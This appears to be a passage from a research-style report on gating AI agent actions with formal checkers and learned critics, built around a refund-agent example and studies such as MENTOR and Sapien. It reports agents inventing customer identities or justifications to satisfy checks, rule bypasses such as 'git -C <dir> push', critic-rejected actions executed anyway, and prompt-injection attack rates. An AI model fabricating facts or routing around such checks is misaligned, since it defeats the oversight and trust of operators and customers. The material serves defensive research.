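Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. But an accurate model inside a neural network may not be one that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and suggest allowing for a range of behaviour instead. For the refund agent, that would mean allowing that the customer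 might be unhappy with any of her orders, so the checker could not approve a refund until she said which one.

Their other reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a developer who offers a proof still has to convince others that the world model is accurate, which moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Both points seem right, because explicit assumptions are easier to criticise but can still be false.

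Steve Omohundro, who has proposed similar methods with the physicist Max Tegmark, argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter accepts this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on other systems. For example, a program might send ordinary-looking queries that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's old database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect.

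The two sides disagree less about agents like the refund agent than this argument suggests. In a reply, the co-author concedes that guaranteed safe AI does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas that scientists and engineers understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. By this standard, formal checking suits Plan A, which involves a ledger and a sum, but not Plan B, which depends on what one customer meant. Dickson's argument about physics matters less for both plans, since the company can read its own ledger and test its own refund tool.

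The largest programme based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that it would no longer fund specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

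By May 2026, the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and verification. Its director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on running powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. The gap between model and world is smallest in software, so the change fits the critics' argument as well as the programme's own reasons.

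*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a formal world model as it gains experience and measure how far the model departs from what the agent observes. This measurement would give developers an estimate of ε. The paper cites early results for parts of the idea but does not present a working system.

### Cheap proofs and expensive requirements

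Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling and specification, and was right about proving. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major problem in complexity theory open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

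Nobody doubted the statement of that problem, because mathematicians had agreed on the definitions decades earlier. Once a computer had checked a proof, little remained to argue about. There is no agreed definition of a good refund, so people can still disagree about whether a formally verified refund plan is right.

Easier proofs still help, because a planner that can prove facts about its own scripts will have fewer of them blocked, and developers can verify more of the checker's code. But as proving becomes easier, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine carefully.

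Proponents expect AI to help with this work too. According to the co-author's reply, a modelling assistant could suggest rules and search for surprising plans that the current rules allow. It might well find Plan B, but an employee would still have to recognise that refunding the lamp was wrong and decide what rule to add.

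## Does blocking unsafe actions lead to tasks completed safely?

A gate that blocks the third refund in Plan A prevents a breach of the $500 limit, but it doesn't settle the customer's claim. The agent still has to get a manager's approval, offer a smaller refund or explain why it can't pay. If it does none of these, it stays within the limit but fails the task.

### A hundred refund tasks

Suppose the company tests its agent on 100 tasks without a gate. The agent completes 70 of them, but in 20 of those it breaks a rule, for example by reading a customer's orders before verifying her identity. It fails the other 30, including 10 in which a forbidden refund leaves the accounts wrong. The company then reruns the same tasks with a gate that blocks every violation.

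| Outcome | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 50 | 57 |
| Completed with a violation | 20 | 0 |
| Failed | 30 | 43 |

Of the 20 tasks that the agent used to complete by breaking a rule, it now completes 5 by a permitted route and fails 15. It also completes 4 of the 10 tasks that it used to fail because of a forbidden refund. False blocks cause it to fail 2 of the 50 tasks that it used to complete safely.

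For each task i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the task correctly and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation. Over n tasks,

success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

The gate lowers the success rate from 70% to 57% but raises the safe success rate from 50% to 57%. If the company counted only blocked violations, it would report a perfect result, even though just 9 of the 30 tasks that used to involve a violation are now completed safely.

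### The verifier tax

The best-known measurements of this gap come from Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. They compared three agent designs:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes an action, which runs immediately.
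- **Triad:** the same model acts as planner, actor and critic. If the critic rejects an action, the actor can revise it, with up to three attempts per turn.
- **Triad-Safety:** this is Triad with the company's policy rules added to the critic's prompt.

Each model ran every task three times under each design, for 2,970 runs in all. A script then checked the records for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer, acting without the customer's confirmation, and making up data such as a customer's identity.

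| Model and design | Airline, completed | Airline, completed safely | Retail, completed | Retail, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
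| GLM-4-9B, Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The critic intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions (with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks), but safe success stayed below 5% in all but one of the 12 combinations. The "tax" is the extra computation. The designs with a critic used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, though the planner accounted for some of the increase.

Sah and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success mainly to poor recovery. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and either looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. In 28 runs, the critic rejected three proposals in a row, giving the same reason each time, and the system then carried out the last proposal anyway. The agent completed its task in only one of those runs.

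Poor recovery is only part of the explanation, because these agents succeeded in just 21.3% of runs with no rejection or tool error. They succeeded in 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors, and in 7.7% of runs with both. The reported recovery rate of almost zero for GPT-OSS-20B after safety rejections in retail is based on three cases.

The critic also let through the most common violation, made-up data, which the audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a critic, a customer declined to share her details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool opened an account. The critic was instructed to approve every search for a customer's record, so it would have approved this one too. The 94% interception rate therefore can't include most of these violations. A formal rule that accepts only names and numbers supplied by the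 customer or a tool could catch them, and Sah and colleagues propose a check of this kind.

Dantas and colleagues interpret the study as evidence that blocked agents look for a way around the check. The results don't establish this, since the agents also made up identities when no critic was present. Dantas and colleagues rate the finding's certainty "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it. Larger models may also recover much better after being blocked. In the study, adding a weak critic to a weak agent produced very few safe successes and hardly changed the number of completed tasks.

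### Fixed checks that raised task success

Blocking can also increase the number of completed tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline tasks from τ²-bench, where many tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the agent left the database in the wrong state but no tool reported an error.

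They added four short programs that read the database before each change and block the call if it breaks a particular rule:

- Cancel only bookings that are eligible for cancellation.
- Follow the baggage allowance.
- Never change the number of passengers.
- Read a record before changing it.

The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval: 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with 750 new runs showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

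Most of the gain came from tasks in which a check blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one of these tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The check used the booking record, so the customer's claims could not affect it.

The four checks varied in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the gain. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them mistakenly. In another task, the agent was repeatedly blocked and failed all five attempts.

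With the checks, GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but the interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test. They wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Similar checks brought no gain on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls.

The two studies differ partly because of how violations affect the score. Forbidden changes to an airline booking usually make the final database wrong, so blocking them gives the agent a chance to complete a task it would otherwise fail. But an agent that looks up a customer under a made-up name can still leave the final database correct, and blocking that search removes a shortcut to success. In recorded τ-bench runs, *SABER* (2026) found that each additional wrong step that changed the environment cut the odds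 of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower a 50% chance of success to about 7%.

### Refusing more and completing less

Fixed checks don't always help, even on airline tasks. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separated 24 tasks in which the agent must refuse a forbidden change from 26 in which it must make a permitted one. ToolGuard, an existing system of code checks, raised GPT-5.4's success rate on the refusal tasks from 86.5% to 96.9% but cut it on the permitted changes from 43.3% to 21.2%, so overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. The same checks would have looked beneficial on a benchmark with a high enough share of forbidden requests.

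PolicyGuide improved both groups, to 97.9% and 58.7%. It turns the policy into a flowchart, and a second model tracks the agent's position on it. Before each reply to the customer, this model gives the agent the next required step.

Guidance helped most on telecom tasks, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, explain a fix and confirm that it worked. Many of these steps involve no call that a gate would check. Kang and colleagues counted runs that both succeeded and followed every required step, a strict measure of safe success. The rate was 17.5% without a guard, 13.1% with a critic that checked only calls that change data, and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide gives no guarantee, though, because an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

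### How MENTOR advises a blocked agent

MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, combines formal blocking with advice. Claude Opus 5 first translates a company's manual into temporal rules and limits on arguments. A program then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. For each position in the game, the program marks two kinds of call:

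- Unsafe calls break a rule now or make a later breach unavoidable.
- Progressing calls bring an unfinished duty closer to completion.

If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests a distance check for the same two cities. If only an argument is wrong, an SMT solver looks for permitted values. For example, if the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR returns the same call with "economy" filled in.

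Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, which blocked calls without suggesting what to do instead. They used MENTOR's translation process to write AgentSpec's rules, which makes the comparison fairer, although the two systems also differ in how they interpret text. The table shows average success in a single run across four sets of tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Agent | No check | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
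|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 33% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 56% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62% | 65% | 68% |

The advantage over AgentSpec is large for the three small models but only about three points for Qwen3.6 27B, the largest. Stronger agents may need less advice because they can work out a permitted step themselves.

In one run, the agent, Gemma 4, made 50 calls, and the learned critic, DynaGuard, blocked nearly all of them on the grounds that the agent had to ask the customer for confirmation. The manual did not require confirmation for those lookups. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it reached its limit.

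MENTOR depends on the accuracy of two language models, the one that translates the manual and another that turns requests and tool results into facts. On one set of tasks, the share that Qwen3 completed in all three runs fell from 80% to between 2% and 7% when an untuned open-weight model replaced GPT-4.1 in the second role. MENTOR also can't yet handle tasks that require a conversation with a customer, so the refund agent could not use it. The four sets of tasks come from a benchmark by the same researchers, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

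### Four responses to a blocked action

When a gate blocks the $160 refund in Plan A, the company can choose among four responses.

| Response | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The agent learns only that the refund did not run | It repeats the call or gives up |
| Refusal with reasons | The agent learns that the total would be $530 and the limit is $500 | It claims an approval that nobody gave |
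| Substitution | The system proposes or makes a refund of $130 | The customer gets $30 too little |
| Handing over | A manager decides whether to allow $530 | The customer waits and staff spend time |

**Explaining denials helps modestly.** In the LeanGuard experiments, telling agents which rule had failed and how to meet it cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Both shares are low partly because the policy never allows some of the denied actions.

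The wording of the message can matter much more. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on failed tool calls. Agents that lacked a permission they could restore by logging in again never recovered if the message gave only the cause. They recovered in 28% of runs if the message included a request to re-authorize, and in 53% if it named the login tool. When a login had expired and the message suggested a terminal command that the agent couldn't run, GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. These were ordinary tool errors with a legitimate fix, but the results suggest that a refusal should name a next step the agent can take.

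Where the message appears can also matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) repeated each error in a new user message, along with a sentence of guidance. This raised success after visible errors by 10 to 14 percentage points on one benchmark but made no measurable difference on another. Woo and colleagues consider it correct for an agent to stop and tell the user when it can't obtain a permission it needs.

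Telling an agent why its action was blocked can also lead it to invent facts to meet the requirement. In the MENTOR experiments, a travel tool's error message said that business class required an urgent business need, and agents without a shield often made one up. A gate that tells the agent which condition is missing should therefore check that condition against a record the agent can't write to.

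**Substitution works best when the user wouldn't mind the change.** Most of LeanGuard's proven repairs were of this kind, since they changed the payment method but not the amount. Tasks succeeded in 16 of the 22 cases where the agent later made the repaired call itself, and in 7 of the 66 where it didn't, though the agents that found the repair may already have been doing better. Reducing a refund from $160 to $130 follows the rule but may leave the customer dissatisfied, so the agent should at least tell her. MENTOR suggests the repaired call and leaves the agent to make it.

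**Transferring a customer to a person can be the correct way to complete a task.** In one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer claims to have booked ten hours ago, but the record shows the 24-hour period for a full refund has passed. The critic blocks the refund. The agent explains the policy and eventually transfers the customer to a person, which the benchmark counts as success.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that give the agent a limited number of retries, then block the call permanently and send a person the full history. This is safer than carrying out the last rejected proposal, which is what Sah and colleagues' system did. But transferring a task too soon stops the agent from finishing work it could have completed. Kang and colleagues traced 10 of 18 failures in one audit to premature transfers.

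The best response to Plan A is probably to ask a manager, because the customer may well be owed the full amount. If no manager is available, the agent can offer $130 now and explain that the rest needs approval.

### What decides whether a check costs or gains tasks

The effects in the 100-task example can be written as a formula. Without a check, let S be the share of tasks completed safely, U the share completed with a violation, and D the share that fail because of a violation. Suppose the check blocks every violation, false blocks ruin a share b of the safe tasks, and agents recover in shares r and q of the tasks in U and D. Then

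change in safe success rate = rU + qD − bS

change in success rate = qD − (1 − r)U − bS

In the example, the first line gives 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 percentage points and the second gives 4 − 15 − 2 = −13.

Checks therefore increase task completion most when violations spoil the result and the agent can find another way, as with the airline cancellations. They reduce completion when the agent relies on violations to succeed, but those tasks never counted as safe successes. The safe success rate falls only if checks, through false blocks or by using up the agent's turns, ruin more tasks that would have succeeded safely than the agent recovers. Agent-C's small gain in safe success with GPT-5 is consistent with this, as is OpenAI's snapshot of coding agents, in which the agent found a safer way to continue after four of seven denials.

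False blocks are a bigger problem on long tasks. If a check has an independent 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each acceptable action, about 8% of tasks with 20 such actions will contain at least one false block. At 2%, about 33% will. An agent can recover from some false blocks, especially if the refusal includes a next step.

Checks help better agents less. Reddy and colleagues' checks blocked something in 83 of GPT-4o-mini's 250 runs but in only 43 of GPT-5.2's. As violations become rarer, U and D shrink while S grows, so a false block rate that was acceptable with a weak agent can make a strong one fail more tasks than the check saves. The company may still want the check if a single violation could do serious harm.

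## How can learned review and formal verification be combined?

A formal checker stops Plan A, and a critic has some chance of stopping Plan B, so the refund company has good reason to use both. It can connect them in four ways:

- The critic and the checker both review each action, and either can stop it.
- A model drafts the formal rules, and a checker enforces them.
- A formal rule asks a model one narrow question, such as whether a message contains a complaint.
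- A program learns from past traces how often each situation leads to a violation, and a formal method calculates the risk.

The effect of a model's mistake depends on how the two methods are combined. If either check can block a plan, a wrong approval by the learned critic matters only when no rule covers the violation. If a model drafts the rules, a mistake in a rule affects every action the rule applies to until somebody notices.

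### Two checks, each with a veto

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model suggests plans and a bank of critics tests them. Hard critics check correctness, for example with the plan validator VAL, a simulator or unit tests. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge things like style and the user's preferences. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

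The loop returns a plan once it passes all the hard critics, so the loop is as sound as they are. The number of problems it solves depends on the model, which must propose a plan that can pass. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan.

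*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling task, with up to ten rounds per task.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
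| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Gundawar and colleagues stress that every plan the loop returns is correct. The critics were the benchmarks' own grading code, so any plan they accepted was bound to be graded correct. Agent-C's 100% compliance likewise follows from its set-up. When the loop fails, it returns no plan. After ten rounds, GPT-4o had no acceptable itinerary for about three quarters of the 180 travel requests.

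These models date from 2024. The claim that language models can't verify plans no longer holds for short puzzles, which GPT-5 judged almost perfectly without a formal checker. The design doesn't depend on that claim, because a sound critic gives the same guarantee whichever model proposes the plan.

In Kambhampati and colleagues' loop, a plan needs only the hard critics' approval. Plan B would pass all of the company's formal rules, so for the refund agent, the learned critic must also be able to veto plans.

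### Which verdict is final

If both checks can reject a plan, the company has to decide whether anything can overrule a rejection. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives the rule that a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval.

Wahi's system edits prompts automatically and doesn't control an agent's actions, but the same question arises. One model drafts an edit p and another, the Teacher, grades it. Let M(p) be 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, and T(p) be 1 if the Teacher approves. The system applies the edit only if

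M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall afterwards. This formula treats the two checks alike, since either can stop the edit. They differ in what can change their verdict. A persuasive justification might win over the Teacher, but it has no effect on a program that counts edits.

Over about 50 rounds of editing, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, both the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved an edit that then made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system could undo those edits, but the refund company lacks this third safeguard because it may not get a mistaken payment back.

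Fixed programs can also fail. In an early prototype, a model was supposed to improve a judge's instructions but replaced the scoring rubric in them with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the test program filled in a default score of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the human scores, so the system promoted the broken instructions as an improvement. LeanGuard's rule that missing data can never authorise a call guards against this kind of mistake.

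Running the mechanical check first also saves money. In Wahi's system the check costs almost nothing, while the Teacher uses about 10,000 tokens and a full re-evaluation uses tens of millions. But the planner's instructions need to include the rules that the check enforces. In Wahi's system, the models' instructions allowed up to three new examples per edit, while the check rejected any edit with more than one. This mismatch caused two of the 13 rejections.

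Claude Code uses the same order. According to Anthropic, a deny rule in a company's managed settings blocks an action before auto mode's critic receives it, and nothing can override the block. The critic's own "hard deny" rules are weaker because they are written in ordinary prose and a model decides whether one applies.

Fixed rules that match the text of a command are easy to bypass by accident. In one of Anthropic's examples, a rule that prompts the user before any command beginning with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which also pushes code. For companies that need a firmer boundary, Anthropic recommends a separate program that inspects the full command.

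A fixed rule can also bypass the critic. If a developer has allowed `npm test`, a matching command runs without review, even with a harmful argument that the developer didn't foresee. The action then runs if either the rule or the critic allows it, which is much weaker than requiring both. Claude Code has a setting that suspends these permissions and sends the commands to the critic, which adds some delay.

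### How many violations two vetoes miss

Suppose a critic misses 17 of 100 violations, the rate from Anthropic's March test of auto mode, and the company has correct formal rules covering 60 of the 100. If the critic and the formal check can each veto a plan, a violation gets through only if the critic misses it and no rule covers it.

If the critic's misses are spread evenly, 40% of them fall outside the rules. That leaves 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 violations, or about 7. But most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had authorised. If 15 of the 17 are of this kind and no rule covers consent, at least 15 remain.

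| Where the critic's 17 misses fall | Covered by a rule | Not covered, so they get through |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| 15 of them concern consent | at most 2 | at least 15 |

The company can't tell which row applies from the overall rates. If a critic misses m of N violations and the rules leave u uncovered, the number that gets through can be anything from

max(0, m + u − N) to min(m, u)

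With m = 17, u = 40 and N = 100, this range runs from 0 to 17, so adding the formal checker might remove all, some or none of the misses.

Which violations the rules cover therefore matters more than how many they cover. Ten more rules about amounts would raise coverage without removing any consent errors, but a rule that accepts only approvals from a manager's own records could remove many consent errors, even if few violations involve consent.

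Vetoes also add up the false blocks. If the critic wrongly blocks a share f₁ of acceptable actions and the checker a share f₂, the combined share f satisfies

max(f₁, f₂) ≤ f ≤ f₁ + f₂

The upper end applies when the two checks never block the same acceptable action. If the critic blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions and the checker blocks 1%, f could be as high as 1.4%. If blocks are independent from one action to the next, a task with 20 acceptable actions would then have about a 25% chance of at least one false block, compared with 8% for the critic alone.

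A company could reduce false blocks by stopping an action only when both checks reject it. In the even case, that would stop only the 49.8 violations that the rules cover and the critic also catches, so about half would get through. A better way to reduce false blocks is to send the critic's doubtful cases to a person while keeping the rules' rejections final.

### When a model writes the rules

A company may not know in advance which rules it needs. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, had a critic learn them from an agent's past runs. While the agent works, a program tests each action against the current rules and asks for another if one fails. After the run, the critic reads the trace and proposes new rules of the form

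□(situation → X action)

where X means "at the next position" and the second part requires or forbids an action. In the game Minecraft, for example, one rule forbade the agent to make a wooden pickaxe when it already had one. The critic bases its proposals on error messages, wasted steps and situations in which the existing rules leave no permitted action.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent and o3-mini as the critic, the completion rate on 100 simulated household tasks rose from 47% to 72%. The agent retried failed tasks with the new rules, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. Many of the rules concerned efficiency, so these results are stronger evidence about completing tasks than about preventing harm.

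LogicGuard drops a rule if the agent tries to break it too many times. This keeps a mistaken rule about pickaxes from blocking the agent indefinitely, but it would be a bad way to enforce a refund limit, because the agent could remove the limit by repeatedly trying to exceed it.

The critic can also write rules only about facts the system records. Gokhale and colleagues found this to be the most common cause of failure on the household tasks. For example, an agent can correctly put four plates into four boxes, one in each, in 24 ways, and a rule covering all of them becomes very complex if the vocabulary treats every plate and box separately. Likewise, no critic can propose a rule against Plan B if the refund company's traces don't record the order.

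VeriGuard also has a model write the policy that a checker enforces. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, applied the idea to written policies in June 2026. Their pipeline produces rules in Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

1. A program builds a list of valid actions and fields from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
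2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts rules from the agent's instructions and the policy documents.
3. A hard critic, built from Cedar's analysis tools, rejects drafts that have syntax errors, contradict themselves, have no effect or don't fit the list.
4. A soft critic, built from two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the draft with the original text.
5. The model revises the draft in response to their feedback.

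Mondl and colleagues used an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Researchers on an earlier project had hand-written formal versions of 23 of these rules. When recorded runs were replayed, the drafted Cedar rules blocked between 94% and 100% of those in which the agent tried to change a record. Claude Opus 4.7 had copied some of the constraints in the drafted rules from the earlier project's code because the policy text didn't contain them.

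A gate that blocked every change would score 100% on this measure. Most of the recorded runs were ordinary tasks, not attacks, and Mondl and colleagues didn't test whether the agent could still do its job. The two rules broken most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. The recorded runs probably contained few or no confirmations, a problem that also affected the monitoring experiment on AgentDojo. A live agent could have responded to the block by asking for confirmation.

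Mondl and colleagues say the block rate is high because their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones. That is plausible, but some of the blocks may be mistakes, and nobody labelled the runs independently.

In December 2026, AWS offered a similar process as a preview service called Greenlight. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Before approving a rule change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent enforces the approved rules, so the agent can't alter them.

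ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Greenlight also infers rules from an agent's past behaviour, to find unwritten requirements. But past behaviour is an uncertain guide. If the refund agent has often refunded orders that customers didn't complain about, its records may make Plan B look normal.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the launch audience that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", which is true of enforcing a finished rule. Models still make mistakes when they draft rules from ordinary language, so staff approval is needed as a safeguard. It works only if the staff can tell when a rule is wrong.

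### Testing the drafted rules

Someone who reads a rule or tries it on a few examples can easily miss a mistake. A solver can search all possible inputs for one on which the rule gives the wrong result. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a verifier that does this for Common Expression Language (CEL), which companies use to write access rules. The verifier uses the solver Z3, as do Agent-C and VIGIL.

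In one example, an existing rule allows network ports 80 and 443 in a production environment:

`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

Here `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". An AI agent tidies the rule into a shorter version:

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the shorter rule allows port 443 everywhere. To compare the two, the verifier looks for an input x that satisfies

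R₁(x) ≠ R₂(x)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rules. It returns port 443 with `is_prod` set to false, which the old rule blocks and the new one allows. Tests that covered only the production environment would all have passed.

Equivalence tests help only when a correct rule already exists, but the verifier can also test whether a condition holds for every input. For example, if an engineer assumes that every port number is either at most 80 or above 1024, the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

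A third test uses invariants, which are requirements the rule must always satisfy. In Google's example, the invariant requires the rule to reject any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The drafted rule contains a clause that admits privileged workloads to production without checking either condition, so the verifier returns a request that the rule admits in violation of the invariant.

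Invariants would also expose the faulty refund rule that drops the limit once a manager approves any amount. If the company writes its intended limit as an invariant, the solver can find a $5,000 refund that the rule allows but the invariant forbids.

Someone still has to specify the invariant, and a model that writes both the rule and the invariant can make the same mistake in both. It is safer for a person to write the few most important requirements and let the model draft the detailed rules.

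The verifier reports a result as inconclusive if a possible violation depends on a custom function that it has no model of, so that developers don't waste time on false alarms. A company that treated "inconclusive" as a pass would lose the guarantee. Developers also set a depth limit on the search for nested data, and the search can miss problems beyond that limit.

AWS has a comparable tool for Cedar. The tool translates a policy into a formula that covers every request the policy could allow. AWS's example is asking whether anyone but the owner could ever view a resource. The refund company would ask whether the agent could ever refund an order without a complaint, as it does in Plan B.

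### Rules that ask a model one question

Some requirements depend on meaning, so code can't test them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, let a formal rule put a yes-or-no question to a model in these cases. Two of them, Bagdasarian and Tsai, also did the research behind Google's semantic governance policies, where a model judges the whole call. In Sapien, the model's part is much smaller:

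1. Before the agent starts, a model writes a policy for the user's task. It reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so a hostile email or web page can't influence it.
2. The policy lists the permitted sequences of tool calls. It can refer to earlier results, for instance by allowing a payment only for the amount on an invoice that the agent has read.
3. An automaton tests each proposed call against the policy.
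4. Where the policy contains a question about meaning, a model answers it from only the text it needs.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. The policy allows the agent to read that file and to send one email to Alice's address if a model classifies the email as a faithful summary. An attacker who fools the model can change the contents of the email but can't redirect it to anyone else.

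Let D be the conditions that code can test and J the model's answer. Sapien allows the call only if

D ∧ J

Therefore, even if the model wrongly answers "yes", only calls that satisfy D can go through. The formal guarantee covers D, but the assurance that the summary is faithful is only as reliable as the model's answer.

This protection depends on how the rule uses the model's answer. A rule of the form D ∨ J would allow a refund if the total is within $500 *or* a model concludes from the conversation that a manager has approved it. One wrong "yes" from the model would then allow a refund over $500. A company should therefore use a model's answer only to further restrict what the rule allows.

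Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on the assumption that the attacker controlled the agent completely and that every question about meaning was answered "yes". The policies still ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 32% for the list.

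These rates measure what D achieves without J. More than four-fifths of the successful attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, mostly text that the agent wrote. The models' answers might have stopped some of these attacks, but the test can't show how many.

The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. Some failures came from the models that answered the questions. One model rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a single payment. On Toolathlon, Sapien raised the average time per task from 548 to 679 seconds, mostly because writing the policy took 148 seconds. Tests that needed only code took less than a millisecond per action.

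Sapien is weaker when the user's request doesn't determine what the agent should do. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a web page, Sapien reads the page before writing rules for those tasks, so anyone who can edit the page can influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because the user has asked the agent to follow the page.

AWS has also added learned checks to a rule-based product. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), companies can use its guardrails for prompt injection and sensitive data within the policies that control an agent's actions.

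### Forecasting violations from past traces

A gate reacts when the agent proposes a forbidden action, but a forecast could warn the company earlier. ProbGuard uses a formal method to check a probabilistic model learned from past traces. A common model for this purpose is a Markov chain, which lists the situations an agent can be in and gives the probability of moving from one to another. A program estimates these probabilities by counting moves in the traces.

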